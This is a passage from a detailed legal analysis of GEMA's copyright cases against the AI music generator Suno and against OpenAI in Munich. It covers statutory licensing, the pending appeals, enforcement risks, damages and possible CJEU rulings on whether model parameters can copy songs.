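GEMA replies that there would be nothing to edit without its members' works. In its answers to questions about the lawsuits, it warns that money that now supports songwriters could go to the shareholders of large technology companies instead, and that people would lose the incentive to write. According to Welp's slides, the American deals also provide for payment at all three stages at which GEMA wants it. This market evidence supports the structure of GEMA's licence but not the figure of 30 per cent, because the rates in those deals are secret.

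The European Copyright Society also warns that a licensing economy would favour non-European multinationals, and Suno's deals lend some support to this. Suno had just raised more than $400 million, so it could afford to negotiate with several rightsholders at once and settle for past use. A new European competitor could hardly do the same. GEMA's licence would spare it many separate negotiations over compositions, but it would still have to negotiate over recordings with the companies that Suno deals with.

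### What a developer can do if it finds the fee too high

Section 34 of Germany's Collecting Societies Act obliges GEMA to license its rights on reasonable terms to anyone who asks, so developers are not limited to accepting GEMA's price or going without a licence. The terms must be objective and non-discriminatory and include reasonable payment for authors. GEMA must therefore license Suno on such terms if asked, even if some of its members would prefer to see Suno shut down, whereas Universal has no such duty and can refuse for as long as it likes.

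Under section 39 of the Act, a society's rates should normally depend on the financial benefit that the user gets from the works, which supports GEMA's choice of a share of income. But the society must also take appropriate account of the works' share of the overall use. A developer could rely on this to demand a discount for songs it licensed elsewhere, or for software features that add value to the subscription. GEMA would reply that music is the entire purpose of a music generator.

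While the two sides argue about the amount, the developer can use the music legally. Section 37 treats the licence as granted once the developer has done two things:

1. paid GEMA the amount that it accepts it owes;
2. paid the disputed remainder to GEMA under reserve, or deposited it for GEMA's benefit.

A developer with €10 million of relevant net income owes €3 million at GEMA's rate. If it considers 10 per cent reasonable, it pays €1 million outright and the other €2 million under reserve or as a deposit. It then has its licence and can get back some or all of the €2 million if GEMA's rate turns out to be too high. The rule protects it from an injunction, but it still has to find the full €3 million at the start, which could be a serious obstacle for a start-up that spends more than it earns.

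Either side can take such a dispute to an arbitration board at the German Patent and Trade Mark Office. The board examines whether the rate applies and is reasonable, and normally has a year to propose a settlement. The proposal becomes binding unless one side objects in time. If one does, the parties can go to court. Where the rate itself is in dispute, they generally have to go through the board before either can sue.

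No developer appears to have asked the board to review the 30 per cent rate. The procedure is designed for users who accept that they need a licence but dispute its price, so Suno and OpenAI had little reason to use it while they maintained that they owed GEMA nothing. Either company would have much more reason to use it after losing a final appeal. If the board then found that 15 per cent was reasonable, GEMA could ask only half as much from every other music generator in a similar position.

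## The appeals and what the outcome depends on

OpenAI has appealed against the November 2025 judgment, and the Munich Higher Regional Court is handling the appeal as case 6 U 3662/25 e. There is no public confirmation that Suno has appealed against the judgment of 31 July 2026. Until a higher court rules, developers negotiating with GEMA cannot know how much of the two judgments will stand.

### Where the two cases stand

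The case number shows that OpenAI's appeal reached the court before the end of 2025. The Bavarian state's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), gives no date for a decision, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case tracker, lists the appeal as pending. Neither the court nor the parties appear to have announced a hearing date. While arguing about security in the first instance, the defendants expected an appeal hearing after about 18 months, which would be May 2027 if counted from the judgment.

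Suno said on the day it lost that it was considering an appeal. Neither the court, the parties nor a news agency appears to have reported an appeal since. Under section 517 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, the deadline is one month after the court serves the complete written judgment. If the court did not serve it within five months of the ruling, the month would begin then, and Suno would have until 1 February 2027.

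Suno's deadline to appeal has probably passed. On 7 September, The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) described 30 pages of reasoning on fair use, so the full text existed by then. Courts serve judgments on a party's lawyers, and King reports that Suno's lead counsel works in Munich. If Suno received the text by 7 September, it had until about 7 October to appeal.

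Suno seems much more likely to have appealed than to have let the judgment become final. It had rejected the ruling outright, and GEMA would have had good reason to announce its victory if the judgment had become final.

### What the Higher Regional Court can re-examine

In a German appeal, the higher court reviews the law freely but normally has to accept the first court's findings of fact, unless there are concrete reasons to doubt that they are correct and complete. A party can introduce new facts mainly if it could not have raised them earlier, or if the other side does not dispute them.

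The Regional Court's refusal to hear a technical expert is therefore an obvious ground of appeal for Suno. If the appeal judges think the court needed an expert to decide what the model contains, they can appoint one themselves. Suno would find it much harder to deny on appeal that it trained on the six songs, because it did not dispute this in the first instance.

Suno can also point out that it has since retired versions 3.5 and 4, but without a signed undertaking, that probably would not lift the bans on its conduct in Germany.

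Appellants usually cannot object that the first court was in the wrong place, but the Federal Court of Justice decided in 1965 that they can object that German courts lacked international jurisdiction. Suno cited that decision to support a narrow reading of the jurisdiction rules. LG München I replied that the decision settles only that a party may raise international jurisdiction on appeal and does not address how to read the rules.

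GEMA may want to file a cross-appeal to revive its main argument, based on the making-available right, which the Regional Court rejected. If only Suno appeals and the higher court also rejects the argument based on the general right of communication to the public, GEMA cannot return to the making-available argument.

### Enforcement while the appeals continue

An appeal does not by itself stop GEMA from enforcing either judgment. To enforce all four bans and the disclosure order against Suno, GEMA would have to deposit €670,000 in total, but it could enforce a single order by depositing only the amount for that order. GEMA does not appear to have announced a deposit in either case.

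Enforcing early is risky for GEMA. If a higher court overturns the judgment, GEMA must compensate the defendant for the losses that enforcement caused, even if GEMA was not at fault. The deposit does not limit the amount. If 5 per cent of Suno's roughly $300 million in annual revenue came from Germany, 18 months without German customers would cost it $22.5 million in sales. Its lost profit would be lower, but could still far exceed the deposit.

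Because Suno has retired the two models, GEMA would risk less by enforcing the bans but also gain less. A German injunction covers later conduct that is essentially the same, so v6 could breach the injunction if the model contains "Daddy Cool". GEMA would have to prove that with new outputs, and the service now screens lyrics. Any fine would go to the state rather than to GEMA.

Suno or OpenAI could ask the Higher Regional Court to suspend enforcement during the appeal. Courts are reluctant to do this when the claimant has to deposit security, because the deposit already partly protects the defendant.

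### What Suno's revenue figures would give GEMA

While the appeal continues, the disclosure order may be more useful to GEMA than the bans. Suno would have to report the number and extent of the forbidden acts, including how much of each song it used, and its revenue from them. The two sides could still disagree about how much subscription revenue to attribute to four songs.

GEMA needs the figures to calculate damages. German law lets it choose between its members' actual loss, the infringer's profit and a reasonable licence fee. The fee for four songs could be very small. Suppose that Suno owed 30 per cent of $300 million, or $90 million, for all the music it trained on in a year, and that the money was divided equally among 10 million recordings:

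$90,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 × 4 = $36

The example shows that damages for these songs alone are unlikely to put much pressure on Suno, though GEMA would argue that world-famous songs are worth far more than an average recording and that a fee has to reflect what Suno's users can get from the model. The only sum the judgment sets for GEMA is €5,049.70 for lawyers' fees from before the lawsuit, plus interest.

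The figures would be more useful in negotiations, where GEMA could estimate what its licence would bring in from Suno and what Suno might owe for the rest of the repertoire. GEMA would still know the figures if a higher court later overturned the order. Suno would probably ask for limits on their use, since the Regional Court had issued three secrecy orders by the time of the hearing.

### The routes to the Federal Court of Justice and the CJEU

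The losing side can appeal to the Federal Court of Justice if the Higher Regional Court grants leave. If that court refuses, the losing side can ask the Federal Court of Justice for leave. Courts grant leave for questions of fundamental importance, and whether an AI model can be a copy of a song is very likely such a question.

The Federal Court of Justice would rely on the facts found by the Higher Regional Court, so the Higher Regional Court is the last court that can hear an expert on what the models contain. The Federal Court of Justice also does not review how a lower court interpreted foreign law, only whether it took adequate steps to establish that law. The Munich Higher Regional Court would therefore make the final decision in Germany on whether Suno's training was fair use under US law. The Federal Court of Justice can, however, review whether German courts have jurisdiction over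 that training.

If questions are referred to the CJEU, it could settle whether a model's parameters can be a reproduction, whether the text and data mining exception covers them, and what counts as communication to the public. Its answers would affect every ban against OpenAI and three of the four against Suno. The fourth, on training in the United States, depends instead on American copyright law and a German rule on jurisdiction.

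Some of these questions also arise in *Like Company v Google*, the Hungarian case about Gemini. The Budapest court's reference reached the CJEU on 3 April 2025, and Digital Policy Alert lists the case as under deliberation since the Advocate General's opinion of 3 November 2026. CJEU judgments often follow three to six months after the opinion, which would put this one between February and May 2027. Reed Smith expects the ruling to inform how German courts decide the GEMA disputes.

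German judges can suspend a case while the CJEU considers a question relevant to it. If the hearing in OpenAI's appeal would not take place before May 2027 anyway, a suspension would add little delay, and the Munich court would avoid issuing a judgment that the CJEU might contradict a few weeks later.

The wait might not help with the central question. Szpunar advised the CJEU not to answer the questions about training, and if it follows him, the Munich judges would learn more about chatbot answers than about memorisation. They would then have to decide for themselves or refer their own questions. The Hungarian reference has already taken 20 months, and if Munich made a reference in May 2027 that took as long, it would still be pending at the end of 2028.

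### What each ban against Suno depends on

| Act forbidden | Findings the ban needs | If the parameters are not a copy | If there is no jurisdiction over US training | If the exception covers copies in a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying for training in the US | German courts have jurisdiction; the copying was not fair use | Survives | Falls | Survives |
| Copying in the model in Germany | The model has memorised the songs; its parameters are a copy; no exception applies | Falls | Survives | Depends on lawful access and the rights reservation |
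| Communication to the public by offering the model | The model contains the songs; Suno itself gives users access to them; the users are a public | Probably falls | Survives | Survives |
| Copying and communicating altered versions in outputs | The originals are recognisable; Suno is responsible, not the user; the outputs reach a public | Survives | Survives | Survives |

All four bans also depend on the songs being protected by copyright and on GEMA having the right to sue over them. Suno disputed both points. Its own music expert accepted that five of the six pieces had some originality, though often only a little. LG München I mentions no such concession for "Rasputin", whose verse echoes the Turkish folk song "Kâtibim".

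GEMA's claim over "Daddy Cool" relies on a document that Frank Farian signed in 2022 in case he became unable to manage his affairs. It authorised his daughter and his former manager to act for him, and they signed the supplementary agreement with GEMA after his death. Suno disputed their authority. The court heard a witness and concluded that Farian had wanted the document to apply after his death too. If a higher court disagreed, GEMA could lose its claim over this song, but that would not affect the judgment's reasoning on AI.

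### If the memorisation theory falls

Both Munich judgments rely on the idea that a model can contain a copy of a work. Reed Smith points out that no appeal court has ruled on this idea yet. OpenAI's appeal will probably be the first to test it, and a defeat for GEMA there would weaken its case against Suno too.

A higher court could accept that Suno's model can regenerate "Forever Young" but hold on legal grounds that its parameters, which only make certain sounds more likely, are not a copy of the song. GEMA would then lose the ban on storing the songs in the model, and probably the ban on offering the model, since that ban assumes the model already contains the songs for users to call up. The ban on the outputs would survive, because a recording with the melody of "Forever Young" is a copy of that melody whatever the model contains. The ban on training in the United States would also survive,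 because the Regional Court left open whether the parameters are a copy under American law. OpenAI would still be liable for lyrics that ChatGPT displays.

GEMA would lose more if the court decided, perhaps after hearing an expert, that the outputs do not prove that the songs are in the model. If GEMA's own prompts explained much of the similarity, the user would bear more of the responsibility for the outputs. The ruling on fair use would also be weaker, because it relied on simple prompts producing close matches.

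Even if GEMA lost on legal grounds alone, developers could refuse a licence much more cheaply. A developer that may not store a song has to train a new model without it, which OpenAI estimated would take six months. If only the outputs infringe, the developer can filter prompts and block recordings that resemble known songs. GEMA could still demand money for outputs that got past the filter, but it would struggle to justify charging 30 per cent of a service's entire income on that basis. Its claim would be strongest against developers with poor filters.

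### If jurisdiction over American training falls

GEMA would lose the ban on copying the songs for training, along with the related disclosure and damages. It would keep the other three bans, because Suno did not contest the court's jurisdiction over what it did in Germany.

GEMA could try to save the claim by relying on the German rule on foreign defendants who have property in Germany. If that failed too, it or the songwriters would have to sue in the United States, where copyright claims expire after three years. Many American courts count from the day the owner discovered, or should have discovered, the infringement. Suno told the Munich court that it had downloaded the songs between early 2023 and mid-2024, and GEMA reports that Suno admitted the training before GEMA sued in January 2025. The three years could therefore end by January 2028.

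If Suno's appeal also takes 18 months to reach a hearing, it would be heard at about the same time. GEMA may have to file a precautionary lawsuit in the United States before it knows whether it can keep the claim in Munich.

This defeat would hardly help a developer whose service gives German users recognisable songs, because GEMA could still sue over the model and the outputs. A developer whose model reproduces no songs would benefit more. GEMA would have to pay for litigation in the United States to challenge that developer's training. Its demand for payment wherever training takes place would depend almost entirely on new legislation.

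### If the exception is read broadly

A higher court could hold that the text and data mining exception covers a song that stays in the model. Of the four bans against Suno, only the ban on storing the songs depends on this question. Since the exception permits only copying, Suno might then be allowed to keep "Rasputin" in a model on a German server but not to offer that model to the public.

Suno might not benefit even to that extent. According to The Freelance, the court found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs it took from YouTube. If that finding stands, Suno cannot use the exception, however broadly a court reads it.

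The parties also disagree about whether anyone had effectively reserved the rights. GEMA argues that YouTube did so in its robots.txt file, in its terms of use and through its rolling cipher, which GEMA regards as a machine-readable signal. Suno answers that the relevant command was missing from robots.txt until June 2025, about a year after the downloads, and that YouTube holds only a non-exclusive licence and cannot reserve the songwriters' rights. Suno also objects that GEMA's reservation was in the legal notice on GEMA's website, where a program collecting songs from YouTube would not find it. Each side says the other has the burden of proof on this point.

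OpenAI would have more to gain, because it is more likely to meet the exception's other conditions. It could then keep the lyrics in its models and would only have to stop ChatGPT from displaying them.

According to an editor's headnote in Gesetze Bayern, the OpenAI judgment means that developers may compile training material under the exception but not train on it. This is a narrower reading of the judgment than Open Future's. If the CJEU adopted Szpunar's view that the exception generally covers training, the headnote's reading would no longer be tenable.

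GEMA would then have to show in negotiations that an effective reservation covered its songs when the developer copied them, or that the developer had obtained them unlawfully. That would be difficult, especially for older models. If a developer had used lawful sources without a reservation and its model returned no recognisable songs, it would have little legal reason to pay GEMA 30 per cent of its income, unless the EU adopted a payment right like the one the German government has proposed.
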